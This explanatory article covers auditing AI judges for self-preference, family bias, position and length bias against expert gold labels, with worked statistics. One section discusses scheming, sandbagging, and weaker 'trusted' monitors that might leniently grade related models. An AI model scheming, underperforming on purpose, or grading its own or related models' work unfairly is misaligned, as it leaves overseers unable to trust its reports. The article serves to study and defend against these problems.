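# Auditing an AI judge for self-preference, family bias and proxy preferences against human gold labels

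## What an audit of an AI judge measures

An AI judge is a language model that grades the work of other language models. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because no simple program can tell sound medical advice from unsound. Judges rank models on benchmarks, supply feedback for training, and monitor AI agents for misconduct. To audit a judge, a researcher compares its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts taken as correct, ideally from qualified humans who do not know who wrote each output. Every judge makes mistakes, but scattered mistakes mostly cancel out over many verdicts, so an audit for bias looks for mistakes that consistently lean the same way.

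Judges commonly work in one of three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In scoring, it reads one output and gives a number. For example, in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of AI coding agents' sessions from 1 to 10, and some gave consistently harsher ratings than others. With a rubric of yes/no criteria, the judge checks one requirement at a time, such as whether the answer mentions a drug interaction, and a program adds up the results. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the drawbacks of the first two formats. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences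 and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

### Three biases

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers nearly three places higher than the other seven judges did. Stricter formats may not help much. Ansari and colleagues cite Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found that self-preference persists even under fully objective yes/no rubrics.

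Family bias is the same extra favour for outputs of related models, such as those from the same developer or series. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) found that judges based on T5, an early series of language models, tended to give summaries by T5 models higher scores than judges built on other series did.

A judge shows proxy preference when it favours a feature that often accompanies quality, such as length, even though the feature itself adds none. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and pasted the reworded copy in front of the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Newer judges may be less susceptible to such padding. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and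 Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them and found almost no correlation between extra length and winning (0.01 at most). In the medical rankings, however, a doubling of length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, though some of the longer answers were presumably better.

### Why a weak judge can still be biased

None of this takes a goal or a plan. The judges that Liu and colleagues tested make the point well, because their grading is a single formula:

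score = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₍<t₎, S)

Here hₜ is the t-th word piece of the summary, h₍<t₎ is everything before it, S is the source article (or a human-written reference summary), and the weights wₜ are normally equal. The score measures how probable the model finds the text. But a model also writes by choosing word pieces that it finds probable, so a grade built from the same probabilities gives its own prose an advantage. Liu and colleagues found that judges built on BART, T5 and GPT-2, models from around 2019, gave inflated scores to text from their own underlying model, especially when judge and writer matched in size and fine-tuning. They had human ratings for only a few hundred summaries, too few to settle how much of the advantage the texts deserved. A modern chat model grades by writing out a verdict, so the formula does not apply directly, but familiar-sounding text may still benefit.

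AI safety researchers worry about scheming, which Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its true capabilities and objectives. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a conservative way to rule this out, which is to test whether models are capable of the strategic thinking that such deception needs and trust only those that are not. These weaker models, together with a limited supply of trusted humans, then oversee the stronger ones. In the discussion under the post, its author explains that calling a model "trusted" means being confident that it is not treating its overseers as adversaries. That confidence concerns the model's intent and gives no reason to think that it grades accurately, and a weaker model may well grade worse.

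Developers already use older models to grade newer ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, also an Anthropic model, graded transcripts of the newer model for signs of deliberate underperformance. A researcher then read the sampled transcripts that Sonnet 4.5 had flagged. If Sonnet 4.5 were lenient towards related models, it might fail to flag some transcripts that it should have, and a review of the flagged transcripts would not catch this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more broadly that even AI agents that are not scheming could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because their errors are systematic and hard for humans to spot.

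### The raw win rate and the excess

We can learn little from how often a judge picks its own answers unless we also know how often experts prefer them. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's in 100 pairs and picks its own in 75. If experts who don't know who wrote each answer prefer the judge's in 70 of those pairs, then the judge mostly picks its own answers because they are better, and the excess is 75 − 70 = 5 points. If the experts preferred its answers in only 50 pairs, the excess would be 25 points.

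A low win rate can also make a biased judge look fair. If a weak model picks its own answer in 35 pairs out of 100 but experts prefer its answers in only 20, its excess is 15 points, three times that of the judge with the 75% win rate.

The excess is also a net figure. A judge that wrongly promotes ten of its own answers and wrongly rejects five others has an excess of 5 points, the same as a judge that wrongly promotes five and makes no other mistake.

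Both patterns turn up in the medical rankings of Ansari and colleagues. Their main measure takes the average rank that the seven other judges give an answer and subtracts the rank that its own author gives it. Each answer faces seven rivals, so one place is worth a seventh of its comparisons, or about 14 points of win rate. That conversion puts their results in the same terms as the example above:

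| Judge | Own answer beats a rival's, by its own ranking | Same answers, by the other seven judges' rankings | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | about 86% | 14 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | about 48% | 42 points |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | about 20% | 10 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | about 14% | 5 points |

Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every other model, and the quality of its answers largely justified this. Its excess could hardly have been larger, since 86% leaves room for only 14 more points. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers of the eight and rarely ranked themselves ahead, so a check on win rates alone would have found no self-preference in either, even though each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

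However, Ansari and colleagues measured bias against other AI judges, and the physicians' blinded review was still incomplete when they wrote the paper. Each judge ranks its own answer higher and so pushes the other seven down, which widens every gap. If this were the only distortion, the average bias across the eight judges would shrink from 1.22 places to about 1.07. Shared preferences are harder to correct for, because pooling judges does not remove a bias they all share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out.

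A model's style and the quality of its work appear in the same text, which makes it hard to tell which one a judge is responding to. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this confound as unavoidable in ordinary tests on generated text. It also affects measurements of family bias when one model family writes better answers. Researchers try to separate style from quality by using expert ratings of the same outputs, tasks with checkable answers, or pairs of equal quality, or by changing the author's name.

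### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

The first well-known attempts used models that are now several generations old, but later designs largely respond to questions they left open. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six models. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between humans.

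To test for self-preference, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under an AI judge with its win rate under the human voters, the subtraction described above. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. With so little data, they declined to say whether the bias was real. They had controlled for average quality but not for style, and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

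In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated why models prefer their own output. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked it separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. This suggests that recognition causes the preference but doesn't prove it, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, because something else about the text could cause both.

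They also acknowledge that they had no human ratings of the summaries' quality, a gap that matters more for an audit. Instead, they compared two models' judgments of the same pairs and found that the models' scores for their own summaries added up to more than 1. For example, if one model prefers its own summary in 70% of pairs and the other prefers its own in 50%, then in at least 20% of pairs both prefer their own, and they cannot both be right. Some of the preference is therefore unearned, but this check does not show which model's.

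### Position bias and asking twice

Anyone who compares answers in pairs has to deal with position bias first, a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge always picks the first answer and its own answer always comes first, it will win every comparison even if it has no self-preference.

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by showing each judge two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When Claude-v1's verdict changed with the order, it nearly always favoured the first answer. Part of this bias was towards the label "Assistant A", since Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the assistants were given different names.

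The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice with the order swapped, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and record anything else as a tie. With a large sample, a researcher can instead randomise the order and let the effect average out. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, so the strict rule would have left Llama 2 with a verdict on only about one pair in nine. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest where two answers are close in quality. The strict rule therefore disproportionately turns those pairs into ties, even though they are the ones where a mild self-preference could tip the verdict.

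Asking the judge in both orders doubles the cost. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that simple classifiers reading a judge's internal activations during the first ordering predicted which verdicts would flip, for all four judges tested. Repeating the prompt in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from one half, and got values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) gave almost identical verdicts on every rerun despite their strong bias. Small, cheap models were generally the most biased, though GPT-5.4-mini (0.013) was less biased than the full GPT-5.4 (0.083).

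A good result on one task may not transfer to another. In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a mild 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model gave 908 order-dependent verdicts, and in 794 of them it chose the second answer in both orders. Testing whether a judge calls a tie between two identical answers isn't enough either. The judges given that test in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) called a tie every time, but order effects appeared when one of the two answers had citations.

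When a judge assigns scores, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can also affect its choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing that order evened out the bias but clearly improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 comparisons. Swapping the two answers in a pairwise comparison corrects only for their order, so a judge that prefers its own answer in both orders still passes the swap test.

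## Expert human ratings as the standard of comparison

Human experts are the best source of gold labels, but they make mistakes and often disagree. If two experts agree on only 70% of items, a judge that agrees with one of them on 70% is doing about as well as a second expert would.

### Making gold labels

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends expert raters whenever possible and highly trained crowd workers at the least. Researchers who know the task well can also do the rating themselves.

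Raters should not know who wrote each output. If a physician distrusts a developer and sees its name, that distrust ends up in the gold labels, and a fair judge will then look biased towards the developer. Deleting the name is not always enough, since a chatbot sometimes mentions its maker in the answer itself. Humans can also have position bias, so it's worth shuffling the answers for them.

Written criteria reduce disagreements that have nothing to do with quality, such as when one rater rewards brevity and another rewards caution. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria. Several physicians validated the 34 standard criteria used in one subset, which cover critical behaviours such as referring emergencies. Someone still has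 to decide whether each answer meets the criteria. If a model does this, physicians need to judge a sample of the same answers to check the model's decisions.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters per item. With two, a disagreement leaves no majority and no way to tell which rater is the unusual one. Many studies also include attention checks, items with an obvious answer, such as a pair in which one reply addresses a different question. These catch careless raters but not careful ones who lack the relevant expertise.

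When raters disagree, researchers can settle on one label by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a senior expert, or they can keep all the labels. A majority vote treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict, so a judge that sides with the one dissenter gets the same penalty as a judge that contradicts everyone. The dissenter is sometimes right. Calderon and colleagues note that in hate speech, a single rater from an underrepresented group is often the one who notices what is offensive. Discussion may produce better labels, but the raters' verdicts are then no longer independent, so researchers who want to measure agreement between raters should record the verdicts before any discussion.

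### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that a judge and an expert grade the same 200 outputs. Each passes 90% of them, and they agree on 85%:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
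| Judge passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two raters who each passed 90% of outputs at random would both pass an output 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

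A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. As the table shows, this judge's kappa is so low because it failed only 5 of the 20 outputs that the expert failed. Its specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails, is therefore 25%. A judge that passed every output would agree with the expert on 90% of them, more than this judge does, but its kappa would be 0. This difference between agreement and kappa matters a great deal for safety monitoring, where bad outputs are usually rare.

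But kappa depends on the mix of labels. If the judge and the expert had each passed half of the outputs, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Publishing the whole table along with the kappa is therefore safest.

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also handles missing labels. Calderon and colleagues report that pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time on a sample of 120 comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49. Chance agreement was about one third, because the experts could choose either answer or a tie. Zheng and colleagues reported 81% agreement between humans, which is higher partly because it excludes ties.

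### Can a model replace one human rater?

Calderon and colleagues point out that no standard threshold says how much agreement is enough. Their Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, avoids the need for one by comparing the model with human raters who did the same work. It goes as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the rater set aside.
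2. Find the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the rater's, and the proportion on which the rater's share is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts towards both.
3. Test statistically whether the model's proportion exceeds the rater's proportion minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
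5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For numerical scores, the test uses the distance between scores instead of the share of matching labels.

The size of the allowance matters a lot. Suppose that over 100 items the model is closer to the other raters on 8, the human is closer on 15, and they tie on 77. The proportions are then 85% for the model and 92% for the human. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, because experts cost more and are more reliable, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With 0.2 the model wins comfortably, even though it did worse than the human nearly twice as often as it did better. With 0.1 it does not win. A small allowance would make more sense for a judge whose mistakes could be dangerous, and Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice may depend on how serious errors would be.

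They tried the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which raters compared two chatbot conversations. There GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the experts themselves, but it didn't win against any of the three experts. This may be partly because most items had only two raters, so setting one aside left only one to compare with.

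Results also varied within datasets. On the skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features such as asymmetry. Passing on one criterion is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough with the larger allowance, while the smaller one typically required 100 to 150. Their statistical test requires at least 30 items.

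A model can pass the test without being a good judge, though. In SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the article. Mistral 7B, a small open model, also gave top marks most of the time. It was the only model to pass on consistency, where its scores were at least as close to the other experts' scores as a human expert's were on 87% of items. Yet across all four SummEval criteria, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. This is the kappa problem again, and Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. They also warn that a model can pass because the human raters were poor, so researchers should always report how well the raters agreed with each other.

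If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest also recruiting non-experts and testing whether the model or the non-experts agree more closely with the expert. The same warning applies here, since weak non-experts would make the model look good.

### Replacement without shared raters

The alt-test needs the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. Crowd workers leave after a few items, and an expert who checks long documents may get through only a handful. Its successor, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), removes this requirement. It tests whether a panel of raters stays as consistent when a model replaces one of the raters.

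AltRA-Test draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and takes three human labels for each. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one human label per item, chosen at random. Next, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. It repeats the whole process 300 times to see how much the difference varies. The mixed panel may lose a little agreement, up to a margin that depends on how much the humans disagree:

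margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

This formula applies to the default panel of three. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall to about 0.56. The model passes if the loss stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. The procedure does not use information about who gave which label, so it works even when every item had different raters. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, 11 did not meet the requirements of earlier tests.

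They began with simulations, in which the correct labels are known. Models that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. The new test also accepted more of the good models than the alt-test did at the same rate of wrong acceptances.

Across 201 combinations of 18 models and real datasets, models passed in 71 (35.3%) when prompted to reason before answering, and in 95 (47.3%) when each used whichever prompt suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets. The task usually mattered more than the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, while none passed on persuasiveness or hate speech. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but no model's mixed panel got above 0.61. Models that passed with 300 items typically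 needed about 110 of them.

Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on one dataset of small labelled photographs that came with independent correct answers. Human raters were 94% accurate on these images. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when humans barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. That threshold excludes most of their datasets in which people chose between generated outputs, a kind of choice AI judges are often used to make.

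The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters. If both overrate long answers, their ratings will still agree. A good average can hide a problem with one demographic group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

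Self-preference can go undetected in the same way. If a judge wrote a tenth of the outputs in a test set and wrongly favours its own work in a fifth of those cases, its overall agreement with humans falls by only two percentage points. A judge that passes a replacement test may therefore still be unfit to compare its own outputs with another model's.

### How benchmarks check their judges

Good gold labels can take a lot of work to produce. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The team spent several weeks per paper developing a detailed rubric with one of its original authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria in total, each narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Grading one attempt could still take an expert tens of hours, so the benchmark relies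 on an AI judge.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's on each criterion. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.84 and the much cheaper o3-mini 0.83, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random guessing. They chose o3-mini, which cost about $66 per paper, and called it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge.

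o3-mini's F1 score should be read with caution for two reasons. First, Starace and colleagues treated the human grades as ground truth, so the score does not show how often a second expert would have disagreed with those grades. o3-mini has a lot of room to improve if two experts would agree on 95% of the criteria, but very little if they would agree on 85%. Second, the labels come from only five submissions. A rubric typically has hundreds of criteria, but a judge that misunderstands a piece of code may get many related criteria wrong at once.

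The test doesn't rule out self-preference either. In the main experiment, o3-mini graded six AI agents, one of which ran on o3-mini and two on other OpenAI models. The o3-mini agent got the lowest score of the six, 2.6%, but as with the Qwen models in the medical rankings, even a low score could still be higher than the work deserved.

Anthropic's Bloom measures how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as sabotage or flattery of a user's delusions. One model creates scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, and a judge reads each transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appears, from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judges with these labels. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the labels (Spearman correlation of 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75).

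Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. A judge that always scored two points lower than the humans would still get a perfect 1. But Bloom's main measure counts the transcripts that score 7 or more, and this judge would miss many that the humans had scored that high. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently at the low and high ends. They examined the few large disagreements and found no systematic error. Some came from highly technical transcripts and some from different readings of borderline behaviour. Two humans might well differ on the borderline cases too, so it would help to know how closely a second person's scores matched the first's.

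The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to show how well the judge handles any one of them. They are also too few to check whether a Claude judge is more lenient towards Claude models than towards others. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made, which they say probably helps explain why these two did best.

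### Gold labels made by models

Because human labels are expensive, some researchers use a panel of other models instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used such a panel to build a measure of self-preference called the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. The score is the excess from the first section, but with the panel's win rate subtracted instead of the experts'.

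For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of pairs, while the panel chose Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which shows no self-preference. Comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's instead might have suggested that Qwen favours itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of the same pairs.

Chen and colleagues justify the score with a simple model of how a judge chooses. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own. The function σ turns a difference into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. A fair judge picks the first answer with probability σ(δ) and a biased one with probability σ(δ + b), so

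DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The same bias can produce very different DBG scores. With b = 0.5, a judge whose answers are as good as its rival's wins 62% of the time instead of 50%, a score of 12 points. If its answers are much better (δ = 3), it wins 97% of the time instead of 95%, a score of 2 points. This makes it hard to compare DBG scores from close contests with those from lopsided ones.

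A judge that guesses can also get a high self-preference score. It picks its own answer half the time, so if the panel nearly always prefers the rival's, the difference is close to 50 points. Guessing may explain part of the 41.7 points that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model paired with a 70-billion-parameter one.

The formula also assumes the panel is fair. Otherwise, the DBG score measures roughly the difference between the judge's bias and the panel's, and any bias they share cancels.

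Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the panel, and tested judges from other model families. To check the panel, they asked humans to compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the larger Llama a win rate of 66% and the humans gave it 63%, but they agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. The win rates are similar because the panel favored the larger model in about half of the 26 disagreements. With these win rates, the panel and the humans would agree on 54% of pairs by chance, so 74% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43.

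How much the panel's error matters depends on the size of the bias. Llama-3.1-8B showed a bias of 21.6 points when paired with a larger model from the same family, so a panel error of 3 points would not change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed a bias of 2.6 points, less than the gap between the panel and humans. The check covered only one pair of models, so the error could be larger for others.

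Another human check shows a bigger problem. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. The majority vote of a panel (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) served as the gold label. They then divided the judge's choices into three groups and checked 283 of the panel's decisions by hand:

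| Judge's choice | Panel's choice | What the study calls it | Humans agree with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own summary | The judge's summary | Legitimate self-preference | 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5's summary | GPT-3.5's summary | Unbiased agreement | 90.5% |
| Its own summary | GPT-3.5's summary | Illegitimate self-preference | 43.8% |
| All items | | | 80.2% |

The panel agreed with the human raters on 80.2% of items overall, but on only 43.8% of the items it flagged as biased. If the humans had to pick one of the two summaries, they sided with the supposedly biased judge on the other 56.2%. The percentages imply that only about 30 to 60 items were flagged, so the true rate of agreement on flagged items could be somewhat above one half. Either way, the panel's flags matched human judgment at roughly the rate expected by chance.

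A panel that is reliable on most items can be unreliable on the ones that count as evidence of bias, because the judge and the panel tend to disagree on close calls and on items that one of them got wrong. This is partly a selection effect, and it would arise even if the judge were perfect. Suppose that experts prefer the judge's own summary in 50 pairs and the rival's in the other 50, and that the judge agrees with them every time. A panel that is right 80% of the time will wrongly choose the rival's summary in 10 of the first 50 pairs. The audit then flags those 10 pairs as illegitimate self-preference, though all of them are the panel's mistakes. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is weakest on the items that matter most for self-preference.

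The overall rate of bias may be more accurate than the individual flags. In the example, the panel also wrongly chooses the judge's summary in 10 of the other 50 pairs, so both win rates are 50% and the DBG score is correctly zero. Similarly, the humans in the real study disagreed with the panel on 15.3% of the choices it had counted as legitimate, and these would be biased choices it missed. But errors cancel only if they are equally common in both directions, and we can't check this without human labels.

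Individual flags matter when researchers use them to correct a judge. Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove the bias by adjusting the judge's internal activations, and their best methods reversed 97% of the choices the panel had flagged. Going by the human check, about half of those reversals replaced a choice people agreed with.

When human labels are scarce, it makes sense to use many of them on items where the judge and the panel disagree. Some should still go to a random sample of the remaining items, because a bias that the judge and the panel share never shows up as a disagreement.

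## Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings, author by author

Replacement tests can miss self-preference, so researchers need to sort the scores by author to detect it. Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers isn't enough, because its own answers may be better. Comparing its scores for its own answers with human scores for them isn't enough either, because the judge may be lenient with every author. If it gives its own answers 4.5 out of 5 on average and humans give them 4.2, it may be adding 0.3 to everyone's score.

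Harshness can hide self-preference in the same way. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other seven judges did. But it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than those judges did, which suggests that it was harsh on every model but harsher on the other models than on itself.

### One regression for quality, leniency and bias

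In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) deal with both problems by fitting a regression that predicts the score a judge gives to an output:

judge score = constant + leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + dimension effect + noise

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Constant | The starting level common to all judges |
| Leniency | How much higher or lower this judge scores everyone |
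| Slope × human score | Differences in quality as humans see them; a slope near 1 means the judge's scores follow the human scores closely |
| Self-bias | Extra points that the judge gives only to its own outputs |
| Family bias | Extra points for outputs of other models in the judge's family |
| Dimension effect | A gap between judges and humans on one criterion, such as conciseness |
| Noise | Everything else |

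The judge's scores for unrelated models show what score it normally gives outputs of a given quality. Its self-bias is the average amount by which it scores its own outputs above that score.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with a slope of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25, leaving out the other terms. If humans give the judge's own answer and another model's answer 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

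As with win rates, a difference in quality can hide or exaggerate the bias. If humans give the rivals' answers 0.8 instead, the judge gives them 0.64, almost the same score as its own answers. If humans give the judge's answers 0.8 and the rivals' 0.5, the gap between the judge's scores grows to 0.89 − 0.40 = 0.49, nearly twice the real bias.

### The data and the raters

Spiliopoulou and colleagues took 596 prompts from public datasets, of which 396 were open-ended questions and requests and 200 were news articles to summarise. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families responded to each prompt, producing 5,364 outputs. The same nine models then scored the outputs on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained raters scored each output with the same rubric, and the human score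 was the average of their scores.

All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, and 91% of scores were accurate when checked against a better-trained team. These figures seem hard to reconcile with the average Krippendorff's alpha, which was only 0.28.

When most outputs are good, raters can agree often and still have a low chance-corrected score, as in the earlier example with Cohen's kappa. Suppose three raters mark 100 outputs as either perfect or flawed. All three call 78 outputs perfect and 3 flawed, and on each of the other 19 a single rater finds a flaw. All three therefore agree on 81% of outputs, and a pair of raters agrees on average about 87% of the time. Because only 28 of the 300 marks are "flawed", two raters would agree about 83% of the time by chance. Alpha is therefore (0.873 − 0.830) / (1 − 0.830) ≈ 0.25. The raters agree that most outputs are perfect, but all three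 found a flaw in only 3 of the 22 outputs that any of them marked as flawed.

The real dimensions show the same pattern. All three raters agreed more often on conciseness (88% of outputs) than on completeness (67%), but alpha was lower for conciseness (0.15 versus 0.47).

The 91% comes from a lenient test. Three members of the better-trained team rated 210 of the outputs, and a score counted as accurate if it fell between their lowest and highest ratings. Someone who gave every output top marks would be counted as accurate on any output that at least one of the three also gave top marks. The correlation between the two teams' average scores was only 0.33.

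Skewed scores may not be the only reason for the low alpha. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* reports an alpha of 0.02 for ratings of language and clarity, and 0.88 on a coefficient that is less sensitive to skew. The paper warns that the low alpha may also mean that raters could not tell good summaries from bad ones.

### What the regression found

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than expected from the human ratings. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own outputs. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, boosted the scores of both older Claude models. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.

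The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. If the steps of a five-point scale are 0.25 apart, that is one extra step for about one output in 12. But most models' average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so small effects could change their order. A judge that adds 0.02 to the scores of its own outputs will rank itself above a rival that is 0.01 better.

Self-bias that averages 0.02 can also be larger on individual dimensions. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-bias on logical correctness than on other dimensions, and Mistral Large showed more on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B's negative bias was largest on faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between the models.

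Most judges also showed more self-bias on open-ended questions than on summaries. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that the judges may have seen the older summarisation datasets in training and learned to prefer summaries written by humans or another model, but they could not check this without the training data.

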